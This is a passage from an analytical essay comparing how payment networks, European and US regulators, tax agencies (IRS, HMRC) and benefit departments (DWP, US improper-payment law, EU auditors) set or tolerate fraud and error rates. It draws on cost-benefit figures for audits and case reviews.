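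Comparing these limits, which are 13, 6 and 1 basis points for cards, with Visa's 150 is misleading. The European rates are measured by value and cover only fraud, while Visa's ratio is measured by count, includes other disputes and counts some fraud twice. The European limits also apply to a payment firm's average, while Visa's merchant limit is meant to identify the worst merchants.

### Does authentication reduce fraud?

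The value of fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area rose by 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank. The fraud rate stayed at around 0.002% because payments grew as well. Any rate from 0.0015% to 0.0025% would round to that figure, so the actual rate could have changed by a fairly large amount.

Firms recover some of the €4.2 billion, although it is sometimes described as money lost. Reported losses for 2024 came to about €3.8 billion, of which customers bore roughly two-thirds. Losses rose by 23%, faster than fraud, which suggests that firms became less successful at recovering stolen money. The two totals don't cover exactly the same fraud, because firms sometimes record a loss in a later period than the fraud.

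Within the European Economic Area, card payments without strong authentication had about twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones, by both value and count. When the merchant's payment firm was outside the area, the rate without authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by count.

This is reasonable evidence that authentication helps, but it doesn't show how much. Firms often skip the check on payments they consider safe, which would make the measured benefit too small. The European Banking Authority points out that fraudsters also look for payments that skip it. If every payment required authentication, some fraudsters would switch to other methods, so the total reduction in fraud could be smaller than the twofold difference implies.

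Firms used the fraud-rate exemption for about 29% of the remote card payments that they didn't authenticate in 2024, more than any other exemption. The fraud rate on these exempted payments was 0.09% by value in the first half of the year and 0.08% in the second. The rate for all remote card payments was 0.091%. Risk scoring seems to have kept fraud on the exempted payments close to the average, even without authentication.

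A firm whose fraud rate matched that average could use the exemption only for purchases up to €100. To use it up to €250, the firm would have to cut its rate by about a third. This gives an average firm a commercial reason to reduce fraud, since its customers could then make larger purchases without interruption.

Payments that firms place outside the rules may be a more serious weakness. Firms reported 26% of unauthenticated remote card payments in 2024 as beyond the scope of the requirement, a share the two authorities thought high enough to need investigation. These payments also had the highest fraud rates of any category, at 0.18% and then 0.16% by value. If firms have misclassified some of them, customers are going without a check that the law requires.

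Unlike cards, credit transfers have more fraud on authenticated payments than on exempted ones. This is partly because firms tend to require authentication on larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers are between a customer's own accounts or use secure corporate systems. Authentication also can't do much when a fraudster persuades a customer to send the money. Such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of credit transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% the year before.

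### What would the new European regulation change?

A new Payment Services Regulation would keep an exemption for low-risk payments but leave the details to the European Banking Authority. Under the compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the authority must draft new standards within a year after the law takes effect, specifying when a payment counts as low-risk and how firms calculate their fraud rates. The rates of 0.13%, 0.06% and 0.01% could therefore change.

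The authority would also have to decide how to divide fraud between issuers and acquirers. Suppose an acquirer skips authentication on a payment that turns out to be fraudulent. If the fraud counts towards the issuer's rate, the issuer could lose its exemption because of a decision it didn't make. If it counts only towards the acquirer's rate, the issuer has less reason to block suspicious payments that acquirers send it.

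The regulation would require the authority to weigh fraud risk against consumers' experience, particularly for small payments. This comes close to acknowledging in law that some fraud is acceptable in exchange for convenience. The text gives no method for comparing the two, so the authority would still have considerable discretion.

Other changes would make payment firms bear more of the losses. If a customer loses money and their bank can't show that both it and the recipient's bank monitored the payment for fraud, the customer's bank would have to refund them. Subject to conditions, banks would also have to refund victims of bank impersonation scams within 15 business days, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Both rules would give banks more reason to check payments. Firms would also have to report how often they refuse refunds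 and why, which should make it easier to check their compliance.

None of this is law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. A committee of the European Parliament approved the regulation on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. According to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026), most of the law will apply 21 months after it enters into force. Most of the new rules are therefore unlikely to apply before autumn 2028.

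### The American allowance for debit card fraud

The U.S. cap on debit card fees includes an allowance for fraud losses. The Federal Reserve's Regulation II limits the interchange fee that a bank with at least $10 billion in assets can receive on a debit payment to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the payment. A bank that meets certain fraud-prevention standards can receive another cent. The 0.05% is for fraud losses, and the Federal Reserve based it on the median bank's losses in a survey of 2009 costs. For a bank that meets the standards, the maximum fee on a $50 purchase is 24.5 cents, including 2.5 cents for fraud losses and one cent for prevention.

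Regulation II doesn't penalise banks for high fraud rates, but a bank that loses 0.08% to fraud has to absorb the 0.03% above the allowance, while one that loses 0.02% keeps the difference. Every reduction in fraud therefore saves the bank money, whereas a merchant under Visa's programme saves fees only by getting below the limit. The drawback is that merchants pay the allowance on every purchase, even if the bank has no fraud. Online merchants often also pay for fraud directly when issuers dispute their sales.

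An allowance fixed in a regulation can also become outdated. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the allowance to 0.04%, based on newer data, and raising the prevention payment to 1.3 cents.

Courts have disagreed about whether the allowance is legal. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted it in 2014. In August 2025 a federal court in North Dakota ruled for Corner Post, a truck stop that had challenged the fee cap. It held that the law covers only the cost of authorising, clearing and settling a particular payment, so the Federal Reserve should not have included other costs, such as fraud losses. The court struck down the regulation but suspended its order pending appeal, which kept the cap and its fraud allowance in force.

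## How do tax agencies decide how much evasion to leave uncollected?

Tax agencies have no set limit for unpaid tax like the fraud limits Visa and the EU set for payment firms. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the United States and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) in the UK both estimate how much tax they fail to collect, but neither chooses the amount. Legislators give each agency a budget, the agency checks the returns that seem most worth checking, and much of the unpaid tax it doesn't reach stays uncollected.

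The usual measure is the difference between tax owed and tax paid, which both agencies call the tax gap. As a share of all tax due, it is a loss rate by value. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) estimates the British gap in 2024-25 at £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of tax due.

The IRS publishes two versions of the tax gap. The gross gap is the tax that people don't pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS put it at $696 billion for 2022, about 15% of the tax owed, and expects to collect about $90 billion of that eventually. The remaining $606 billion, or about 13%, is the net gap, as Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The net gap is closer to the British definition, but the two countries have different taxes and methods, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that Americans are less honest about their taxes.

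Much of the tax gap isn't evasion. HMRC attributes 35% of the British gap to carelessness, 16% to error and only 12% to evasion. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates in *Tax Fraud* (2026) that deliberate fraud alone costs the United States $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or 2% to 6% of the tax owed. The wide range suggests how hard it is to measure income that people are hiding.

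### Estimating tax that nobody reported

HMRC and the IRS both rely heavily on random audits. HMRC opens enquiries into randomly chosen returns and uses the results to estimate the tax gap among people who file their own returns, according to its *Tax gaps* (2024). The IRS has a similar scheme called the National Research Program.

Auditors miss some of the unpaid tax even in the returns they examine. *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (HMRC, 2020) explains that HMRC therefore scales up their findings by a "non-detection multiplier". If audits of 1,000 random returns find £200,000 of unpaid tax, a multiplier of 1.5 gives an estimate of £300,000, and a multiplier of 2 gives £400,000. The multiplier is also an estimate, and any error in it causes an error in the estimated tax gap.

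The American figures also rely on old data. The estimate for 2022 draws on audits of individual returns for 2014 to 2016, which the IRS adjusted to match later filing patterns. Its projections for 2020 and 2021 assumed that people still behaved as they had in those audits (IRS, 2023). This assumption is part of the reason the estimated share of tax that Americans pay on time has stayed at about 85%. The next update was due in autumn 2025 but had not appeared by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. No official estimate yet covers the large staff cuts of 2025.

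HMRC updates its tax gap estimates every year, and the revisions can be large. It first put the gap for 2022-23 at 4.8%, then at 5.7% a year later, and now at 6.6%. ICAEW's *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) reports HMRC's view that such changes show why the estimates work best as a long-term indicator. The campaign group TaxWatch points out in *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) that the revisions are almost always upward.

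These revisions would make the tax gap a poor basis for a trigger threshold. If Parliament had set a limit of 5% for 2022-23, HMRC would have met it in the 2024 figures and exceeded it in the 2025 figures, even though only the estimate had changed.

### How Congress sets the American gap indirectly

The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, says there is no universal "correct" staffing level for a tax agency. It considers the balance between cost and service a matter for elected representatives.

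Those representatives have changed their minds several times. Congress cut the IRS budget between 2011 and 2020, then voted nearly $80 billion of extra funding in 2022, and has since made further cuts, according to CBPP's *Senate Appropriators Should Reject IRS Cuts*. The Treasury's inspector general for tax has tracked the effect on enforcement, and Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) gives the main figures:

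| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits started of people with income above $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| Audits started of partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1bn | $10.0bn | $6.5bn |

By 10 January 2026 the audit and collection staff had fallen again, to 17,517. The IRS expects to spend $5.1 billion on enforcement in fiscal 2026, 29% less than the year before. But more money doesn't immediately add capacity to investigate. A reorganisation and training delays contributed to a two-thirds fall in partnership audits in 2024, while the agency was hiring.

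The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026) records that it processed almost 162.8 million individual returns that year. That is about three audits for every 1,000 individual returns, even counting audits of businesses. The IRS doesn't spread audits evenly. For tax year 2021, it has audited 6.6% of people with incomes of $10 million or more and 0.9% of those with incomes of $1 million to $5 million.

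The IRS chooses most returns to audit by computerised screening and a few at random. GAO found that it has also piloted an AI selection method without documenting key parts of it. Much of its checking needs no audit, because computers can compare a return with what employers and banks have reported. Taxpayers misreport 1% of wages but about 55% of income subject to little or no third-party reporting. Congress can therefore also shrink the tax gap by requiring more third parties to report, which may be much cheaper than hiring auditors.

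The effects of the recent cuts will take years to appear. Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5% in 2025, to $93.8 billion, and 87% of it came from collecting tax the IRS already knew about. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that Treasury officials have replied to critics that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. That is good news about unpaid bills but little evidence about hidden income, because audits often take years to bring in money.

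### What HMRC has to achieve

HMRC's main numerical target is for "compliance yield", the tax it thinks it would have lost without its own efforts, rather than for the tax gap. Yield includes estimates of the effects of new laws and of deterrence. HMRC aimed for £50.4 billion in 2025-26 and achieved £50.2 billion, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Its stated priority for the gap is to reduce it by 2030, but it gives no specific rate.

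Compliance yield and the tax gap can rise together. In 2024-25 HMRC's compliance yield reached £48 billion, then a record, but the provisional tax gap rose from 6.0% to 6.4%.

The government is paying for 5,500 more compliance staff and expects its measures to raise another £10 billion a year by 2029-30, which is about 1.1% of all tax due in 2024-25. Even if the plan works perfectly, the improvement could be smaller than the 1.8-point revision to the estimate for 2022-23. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's fiscal watchdog, already includes the expected money in its forecasts, after checking that the estimates are reasonable. The OBR's *Estimating the yield from tax compliance policies* describes the process.

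HMRC says its compliance work returned £22 for every £1 it spent on compliance staff, and £95 for the largest businesses. These are averages, so they don't show how much spending another £1 would bring in.

### What another dollar of audits earns

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates the return to the IRS from spending one more dollar on audits. It uses the agency's internal accounts and logs of auditors' time, and covers in-person audits of individual tax returns for 2010 to 2014.

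The average audit cost $6,418 and brought in $13,930, or $2.17 for each dollar spent. Auditors' wages for the hours they worked on cases made up about a fifth of the cost, and the rest went to managers, offices, computers and other overhead. A study that counted only the auditors' wages for those hours would have found a return per dollar about five times as high.

To estimate marginal returns from average returns, the researchers used a 40% fall in audit rates between tax years 2010 and 2014. Revenue per hour of auditing hardly changed, either overall or within each income group. It should have risen if the IRS had dropped its least productive audits, so the audits it gave up were apparently about as productive as the ones it kept. Restoring them should bring in a similar amount per audit and cost less than the average audit, because about 27% of audit costs are fixed. An additional dollar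 spent on auditing then returns about $2.97 ($2.17 ÷ 0.73), compared with the average of $2.17.

Audits also change what people pay later. Boning and colleagues compared people whom the IRS had chosen for random audits with similar people it hadn't audited. The audited group paid more tax for up to 14 years. In present value, the extra tax was worth 3.2 times what the audit itself had raised, so:

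long-run return = direct return on an additional audit × (1 + 3.2)

| Income group | Average audit, direct return per $1 | Additional audit, direct return per $1 | Additional audit, long-run return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $0.96 | $1.31 | about $5 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $2.18 | $2.99 | nearly $13 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | about $3.20 | $4.35 | about $18 |
| Top 0.1% | $6.29 | $8.62 | about $36 |

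The main result is that another dollar spent on audits yields more than $12 in revenue from taxpayers above the 90th percentile of income and $5 from those below the median. The last two long-run figures are less certain, because too few people in the top 1% were randomly audited to measure deterrence precisely, and the calculation assumes that the richest people respond to audits like everyone else.

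The multiplier of 3.2 matters a great deal, and I think it is the weakest part of the calculation.

The random audits initially raised only about $1,000 each and led to $3,258 of later tax. Applying the same ratio to targeted audits, which raised nearly $14,000 each, assumes that deterrence grows in proportion to the initial revenue. If a targeted audit also led to just $3,258 of later tax, an additional dollar spent on auditing would raise about $3.70 on average across all incomes, still far more than the government needs to break even. These figures exclude the deterrent effect on people who only hear about audits, which would raise the return.

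### Why does checking stop so far above break-even?

The IRS stopped long before the point that the marginal rule recommends because it ran out of money for auditors while worthwhile audits remained. It can't use the tax it collects to hire more auditors, so Congress determines how many it can employ. The tolerated loss rate in the United States therefore depends on politics and budgets, and on these estimates it is well above the efficient rate.

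A limited budget explains only part of the evasion that the IRS leaves uncollected. Moving a dollar of auditing from people below the median income to people above the 90th percentile would raise about $7 more, with no extra spending. But under its guidelines, the IRS aims for a balanced mix of audits, based on criteria other than revenue. There is a case for this balance even though it raises less money, because people who knew that the IRS never audited their income group could cheat safely.

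A defender of the current level could reply that the tax an audit collects is mostly a transfer. If each dollar is worth only 20 cents more in the government's hands, as in the earlier example, $12 of revenue produces a gain of $2.40, which still justifies spending $1. But $5 of revenue produces a gain of $1, and the direct return of $2.99 produces about 60 cents. On this view, the case for more audits depends heavily on deterrence.

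Boning and colleagues compare audits with other ways of raising money. They estimate that each net dollar from additional audits costs taxpayers in the 90th to 99th income percentiles $1.13 and those in the bottom half $1.40, including the trouble of going through an audit. Raising a dollar through higher tax rates on high earners typically costs those taxpayers much more. If the government needs the money, auditing high earners looks like one of the less harmful ways to get it.

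### Objections to spending more

Each extra dollar of IRS funding could bring in less revenue as the agency's budget grows. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, estimates that cancelling $11.66 billion of IRS funding will reduce revenue by $38.6 billion between 2026 and 2035, or about $3.30 for each dollar cut. Thomson Reuters' *After Further Cuts, Experts Discuss the Future of IRS Enforcement* quotes Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center, who says the CBO assumes that each further cut eliminates more profitable work. This implies that each dollar Congress restores will bring in less than the one before.

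Boning and colleagues found no such decline in returns, but their evidence covers only the range between the audit rates of 2010 and 2014. Returns would presumably fall if the IRS raised audit rates far above that range, though current rates are a long way from that level. Brookings' *Compliance and enforcement* reports that the IRS has also lost more than 30% of its revenue agents, the staff who handle complex audits. Their replacements would need training before they could earn similar returns.

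Audits also burden honest taxpayers. The estimates of $1.13 and $1.40 include this burden only as an average, but a person who owed nothing goes through the whole audit for no purpose. The Cato Institute warns in *New IRS Tax Gap Estimate* that excessive enforcement can undermine civil liberties, and that closing the gap completely would be expensive and lead to mistakes. This is a strong argument against aiming for zero evasion, but a weaker one against restoring some of the lost audits. Cato instead proposes simplifying the tax code, which could reduce honest errors without any audits.

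The privacy objection applies even to cheap automated checks, because the agency must hold more data about everyone to run them. The IRS recently shared roughly 47,000 taxpayers' records with the Department of Homeland Security, and a federal judge ruled that it had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to Brookings' *The IRS Spotlight*. Returns per dollar don't include this harm. People who expect the IRS to share their details also have a reason not to file, which could widen the tax gap.

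### Letters or face-to-face audits?

A tax agency with too few staff can do more audits by mail than in person. An IRS audit by mail costs about $564, less than a tenth as much as one done in person. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 85% of audits of individuals were done by mail by 2023, whereas more than 80% were in person in the 1990s. The returns of $5 and $12 come from in-person audits, so they don't apply to most IRS audits of individuals.

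Beer and colleagues examined the tax returns that about 380,000 self-employed Americans filed before and after the IRS audited some of their 2014 returns. They used more than 200 variables, including the IRS's risk scores, to compare audited people with similar people who weren't audited. Face-to-face audits raised the tax that people later reported by 42% if the audit began before they filed their next return, and by 21% if it began afterwards.

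Late letters raised reported tax by 26%, or $1,294, in the first year, while early letters reduced it by $71 in the first year and $127 in the second. The total loss of $198 is small, but it equals about a third of the cost of the audit. The pattern was similar for returns from 2010 to 2013, so it is probably not a one-year fluke.

The researchers suspect a psychological reason why only the early letters backfire, and ruled out differences in the issues that early and late letters covered. Many recipients don't realise that the letter is an audit, and 40% never reply, but neither fact explains why late letters don't backfire too. About half of letter audits start early. Sending them later might raise more tax at little extra cost, but the IRS would need to test this by randomising the timing.

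## How do benefit programmes and their auditors decide what error rate is acceptable?

Nobody in Britain has clear authority to say how much benefit fraud and error is acceptable. The Department for Work and Pensions aims for 2.8% by 2028-29, its auditor uses a 1% threshold, and MPs on the Public Accounts Committee want a tougher target. The loss rate in 2025-26 was 3.2% by value, or £9.9 billion.

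The overall rate combines two very different rates. The State Pension made up 47% of spending, and the department overpaid only 0.2% of it. Without the State Pension, the loss rate was 6.0%. If the State Pension grew to 52% of spending, the overall rate would fall to about 3.0% even if neither rate improved.

Growth in other benefits can have the opposite effect. The National Audit Office calculates that the Universal Credit loss rate fell by 1.2 percentage points in 2025-26, but the overall rate fell by only 0.1 points. Universal Credit has one of the highest loss rates, and its share of spending had grown from 22.3% to 25.7%.

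### What the annual sample counts

Each year the department reviews random samples of claims for five or six benefits. For the others it reuses an older error rate or, if it has never measured the benefit, usually applies the rate of a similar one. The benefits it has sampled account for 91% of spending.

Reviewers put each overpayment into one of three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Amount, 2025-26 | Share of spending |
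|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The claimant gave wrong information or didn't report a change, should have known it mattered, and reviewers at least suspect intent | £6.8bn | 2.2% |
| Claimant error | The claimant gave wrong information or didn't report a change, but reviewers don't suspect intent | £2.0bn | 0.6% |
| Official error | The department, a local authority or HMRC made a mistake or acted too late | £1.1bn | 0.4% |

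The department and its auditor disagree about how to classify some overpayments. When a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, the department can class the overpayment as claimant error, even though its own records show the income. The auditor has objected to this since 2018-19. The dispute affects whether the claimant or the department is blamed, but it has little effect on the totals, because overpayments from this cause came to £62 million in 2025-26.

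Another choice of definition affects the reported error rate much more. Personal Independence Payment helps disabled people with extra costs, and the amount depends on their needs. If someone's needs have lessened but they could not reasonably be expected to know they should report it, the Department for Work and Pensions leaves the overpayment out of its headline figures. These cases came to £1.03 billion in 2025-26. Including them would raise the rate for this benefit from 2.3% to 5.9%, and the overall rate from 3.2% to about 3.5%. The increase in the overall rate is almost as large as the reduction the department hopes to achieve by 2028-29.

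Small changes in the rate may also be due to chance. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary on the website Beyond the Vote, reports that in May 2026 the department pointed out that its rate of 3.2% was better than the official forecast of 3.3%. But the margin of error runs from 3.0% to 3.5%, so the department may not have beaten the forecast. The fall from 3.3% the year before wasn't statistically significant either. Even the fall in the Universal Credit rate, from a revised 9.5% to 8.5%, could be due to which claims were sampled.

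### Where the 2.8% target came from

The department's target began as a forecast. In November 2025 the OBR, the fiscal watchdog, forecast that the department's plans would cut the Universal Credit loss rate to 7.5% by 2028-29. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that this worked out at 2.8% across all benefits and that "this is what we are going for" (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said the figure included only measures that already had funding or legislation, not any the department might develop later.

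The department's earlier aim was to return to the pre-pandemic rate of 3.1%, which the OBR had already forecast for 2028-29. A forecast is a reasonable guide to what existing plans will achieve, but it can't show whether the department should do more. A department that adopts a forecast as its target can meet it by carrying out its plans about as well as expected. Neil Couling, who leads the department's work on fraud, told the committee that the last two forecasts had been too pessimistic.

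The department says 2.8% would be the lowest rate since 2003-04. That comparison includes Tax Credits, an older HMRC benefit designed to allow some overpayments during the year. Without Tax Credits, the rate in 2019-20 was 2.4%, lower than the new target. The department replies that leaving Tax Credits out would be unfair, because Universal Credit has replaced them and inherited many of the same errors. This is a good point, but it doesn't explain a similar gap within Universal Credit, where in 2022 the department was still aiming to reduce the loss rate to 6.5%, one percentage point below the current forecast.

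In February 2026 the committee asked for "a more ambitious statement of intent", according to Beyond the Vote's *66th Report* (2026). It wanted a target low enough to show that the department had cost-effective controls. It also rejected one of the department's reasons for caution, that the public has become more tolerant of fraud. The department's forecasts assume that people's underlying tendency to commit fraud grows by 5% a year.

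The department refused the recommendation in April, saying in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026) that it couldn't accept it until it had agreed with the National Audit Office what "a cost-effective control environment" meant. It also said that reaching 2.8% would be "a remarkable achievement". In May the committee's chair wrote back to ask whether 2.8% was really the lowest rate achievable, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026). He expected the rate to reach 2.8% or lower before the run of failed audits could end.

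The target hasn't changed since. In October a minister told the Commons that the department was still "on track to meet the OBR forecast", as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records.

### Why the auditor may raise his threshold

The auditor gives separate opinions on whether the accounts are accurate and whether the department spent the money as Parliament intended, which is known as regularity. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2025-26* confirms that the accounts give "a true and fair view". The department fails on regularity, however, because a benefit paid at the wrong rate doesn't follow the law that set the rate.

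For this test, the auditor adds overpayments to the £1.2 billion that claimants were underpaid because of official errors. The total is £11.1 billion, or about 3.6% of spending. He leaves out another £3.7 billion that claimants missed through their own mistakes, because they have no legal right to that money until they tell the department about their circumstances.

A 1% threshold is very demanding for benefits other than the State Pension. In 2025-26, official errors in those benefits caused about £1.0 billion of overpayments and £0.8 billion of underpayments, together 1.1% of spending. The department would have exceeded 1% even if every claimant had been honest and filled in every form correctly. But official error is also what the department can do most about, as the committee has pointed out.

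In July 2026, the auditor explained that his threshold should reflect what Parliament expects, because his opinion is supposed to give Parliament a clear basis for holding the department to account. Parliament expects the department to minimise fraud and error, but it has also approved benefits that depend on people's changing circumstances, and a limited budget for checking them. Getting below 1% would probably require redesigning those benefits or doing much more intensive checks, which would cost more and could slow payments.

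He would therefore base any higher threshold on how much cost-effective controls could reduce losses. He may also set different thresholds for different benefits, whose loss rates currently range from 0.2% for the State Pension to 10% for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners.

The UK's Comptroller and Auditor General has not yet chosen a threshold for acceptable fraud and error, and is using Universal Credit as the test case. The Department for Work and Pensions has given his team an assessment of its existing controls and its plans to strengthen them, and the two sides are holding workshops on the main causes of loss. This work will inform the threshold he uses for the 2026-27 accounts. He will also look for sustained reductions in fraud and error, and for evidence that the department spends its money on the right controls.

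### Would a higher threshold help?

Parliament learns very little from an audit qualification that comes every year, whatever the department does. Schofield told the committee that after 37 years the qualification "maybe starts to lose its effect". He would like the auditor to lift it, so that the threat of getting it back would keep pressure on the department. If the threshold for Universal Credit were 7%, for example, the department could pass in a good year and fail in a bad one, so officials would have a reason to care whether they met it.

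Another argument concerns fairness, since the department has to run the benefits that Parliament designed. Couples get less than two single people because Parliament assumes they can live more cheaply together. Couling said this rule saves about £40 billion a year, and he called the cost of people wrongly claiming to live alone, about £1 billion a year, a "down payment" on that saving. No database shows who is living as a couple, so officials have to assess each household individually.

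His comparison shows that the rule is worth keeping, but not whether the department could enforce it and lose less than £1 billion. That depends on the cost and results of further checks.

The main objection to a higher threshold is that it would lower the standard to match the department's performance. The department has failed to meet the existing limit for 38 years and is now helping to produce the evidence for a looser one. It knows far more than its auditor about which errors it could prevent, and it has an interest in making them look hard to prevent. The process is also somewhat circular, because the department won't adopt a harder target until it and the auditor agree on what cost-effective control means, and the auditor will base his judgement partly on the department's evidence.

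If the auditor raised the threshold far enough, the department could also get a clean audit opinion with the same loss rate it has today. It would then avoid a fortieth failed audit, which the committee's chair warned in February would be "a sad and embarrassing milestone", as Dunton reports. Many people would probably take the clean opinion as a sign that fraud had fallen.

The lowest achievable rate can change too. Universal Credit loses almost nothing through errors in employees' earnings, because HMRC passes on payroll data as employers report it. The benefit's designers defined earnings to match that data. Much of the remaining loss comes from self-employed people, who report their own income. A law passed in December 2025 will let the department require banks to help identify claimants with too much in savings. Each such improvement should lower the achievable rate, so the auditor would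 have to keep lowering his threshold.

The objection is strongest if the auditor bases the new threshold on the loss rates the department already achieves. A threshold based on the cost and yield of additional checks would be easier to defend, because it could show that the department should be doing much more.

### What the case reviews cost and save

The government has given the benefits department £6.7 billion to tackle fraud and error over the nine years to 2028-29, with just over half allocated to the last three. In 2023 the civil service's chief operating officer asked departments to save £3 for every £1 they spent on fighting fraud. The benefits department expects to save more than that, but it doesn't judge its performance by the rate of return. It points out that spending in one year can produce savings for many years.

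Targeted Case Review, the programme that rechecks Universal Credit claims, has the most detailed figures:

| | 2022-23 (from August) | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 25,000 | 202,000 | 924,000 |
| Expected hit rate | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Actual hit rate | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Estimated savings | £14m | £89m | £478m |
| Savings per review | £560 | £440 | £520 |

The hit rate fell as the programme grew and was below expectations every year. However, savings per review did not fall steadily, and total savings were 11% higher than expected. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the department had already reviewed the most suspicious claims. Couling's explanation, besides the programme's focus on larger errors, is that the early reviews checked only part of each claim. He said in December 2025 that full reviews were finding errors in about 28% of claims.

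The programme cost about £358 million over the three years, or roughly £310 per review. In 2024-25 it saved about £2,600 for each incorrect claim it found, so a review paid for itself, on average, if it had at least a 12% chance of finding one. The actual rate was 20%.

Under the marginal rule, this suggests the department should review more claims, unless the last ones it selected were much less productive than the average. The savings are also partly hypothetical, because they include future overpayments that the reviews prevented, based on assumptions about how long each error would have continued. In 2023-24 the department changed its assumptions, which increased the saving it counted for each overpayment detected from 2024-25 onwards.

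The calculation also leaves out the burden on claimants, who have two weeks to send in evidence and may have their payments suspended if they miss the deadline. Charities and others told the National Audit Office that they doubted that all of this evidence was necessary. If the department included this burden, the break-even hit rate would be higher than 12%.

The department hopes to save £13.6 billion from these reviews by March 2030, but by March 2025 it had achieved 4% of that. Schofield has said that spending £300 million to £400 million a year on them will save £3 billion to £4 billion a year. The 2.8% target depends partly on the reviews producing much better results than they did in their first three years.

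### The American tests of 1.5% and 10%

The United States sets its thresholds in law. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 covers improper payments, which include overpayments, underpayments and other payments that break the rules. Agencies must also count any payment they can't confirm was proper because the paperwork is missing.

The first threshold determines which programmes need close attention. A programme crosses it if its improper and undocumented payments may exceed both $10 million and 1.5% of its spending, or if they may exceed $100 million, whatever the percentage. For a programme that spends $20 billion, $100 million is 0.5%. Once a programme crosses the threshold, its agency must publish an estimate of the loss rate, a plan to reduce it and a target.

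If a programme's estimated rate reaches the second threshold, 10%, the agency's inspector general must report that the agency hasn't complied with the law. If this happens three years in a row, the agency has to send Congress proposals for fixing the problem, such as changes to the programme's legislation. Payments continue in the meantime, and most programmes face no automatic financial penalty, although states may have to pay if their error rates for food benefits are too high.

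A uniform limit of 10% has the same problem as the British limit of 1%, because it is far too generous for a simple pension and perhaps impossible to meet for some complicated benefits. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the income of low-paid workers, had an estimated error rate above 20% every year from 2012 to 2024. The IRS has to determine where a child lived for most of the year, which is about as hard to check as whether two adults are a couple.

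In 2021 guidance, the White House budget office defined a tolerable rate as the one that results from balancing the risk of improper payments against the controls on them. The rate may include improper payments that an agency can't avoid, and others that it can't prevent without spending too much or interfering with the programme's purpose. Each agency's senior managers set its rate.

This is more candid than the British principle that no level is acceptable, and it allows each programme to have its own rate. But it lets managers set the rate by which their own performance will be measured. Keeping the 10% test as well provides some protection, because managers can't remove a programme from the list of failures by calling its losses tolerable.

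### Europe's attempt to set tolerable rates

The European Union tried to set tolerable error rates for individual programmes and gave up. Its external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, treats errors as material if they exceed 2% of spending. An error is a payment that broke EU or national rules, such as a grant for ineligible costs, and most don't involve fraud. The court estimated the error rate at 5.6% for 2023 and 3.6% for 2024.

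In 2008 the European Commission, which manages the EU budget, argued that a single error threshold made little sense for programmes with very different risks and costs of control. It proposed setting a "tolerable risk of error" for each area of spending at the point where further checks would cost more than the errors they prevented, which is close to the textbook marginal rule. In 2010 it suggested rates between 2% and 5% for research, energy and transport, and for rural development.

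The EU's legislators never adopted these rates. Instead, their 2012 revision of the EU's financial rules required the Commission to act when errors were persistently high. It had to identify the weaknesses, weigh the costs and benefits of possible remedies, and then take or propose action, such as simpler rules or a redesigned programme. This kept the comparison of costs and benefits without requiring anyone to vote for an acceptable error rate. That may have been part of its appeal, since a politician who supported a 5% rate could expect criticism for it at the next election.

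The Commission continued to use the idea less formally in research funding. When it proposed its research programme for 2014 to 2020, it described an annual error rate of 2% to 5% as a realistic objective, given the cost of checks and the need to keep the rules simple for researchers. The auditors kept their threshold at 2%.

The European Court of Auditors' experience suggests that a limit can be useful even if an institution always exceeds it. The court gave its harshest verdict, an adverse opinion, on EU spending every year until 2015. It gave a milder qualified opinion for 2016 to 2018, when it found that errors no longer affected most kinds of spending, and returned to an adverse opinion for 2019. The overall error rate was above the 2% limit in all those years, but the court still distinguished better years from worse ones. The British auditor could do something similar by keeping his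 1% threshold and separately reporting, for each benefit, how far the department is from the lowest rate it could achieve at a reasonable cost.

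## What goes wrong when an institution is pressed to lower its measured rate?

An institution can lower its measured loss rate by making fewer mistakes, measuring less honestly, or turning away people whose cases are hard to get right. If a penalty depends only on the measured rate, all three methods work equally well for avoiding it, and making fewer mistakes is often the slowest and most expensive.

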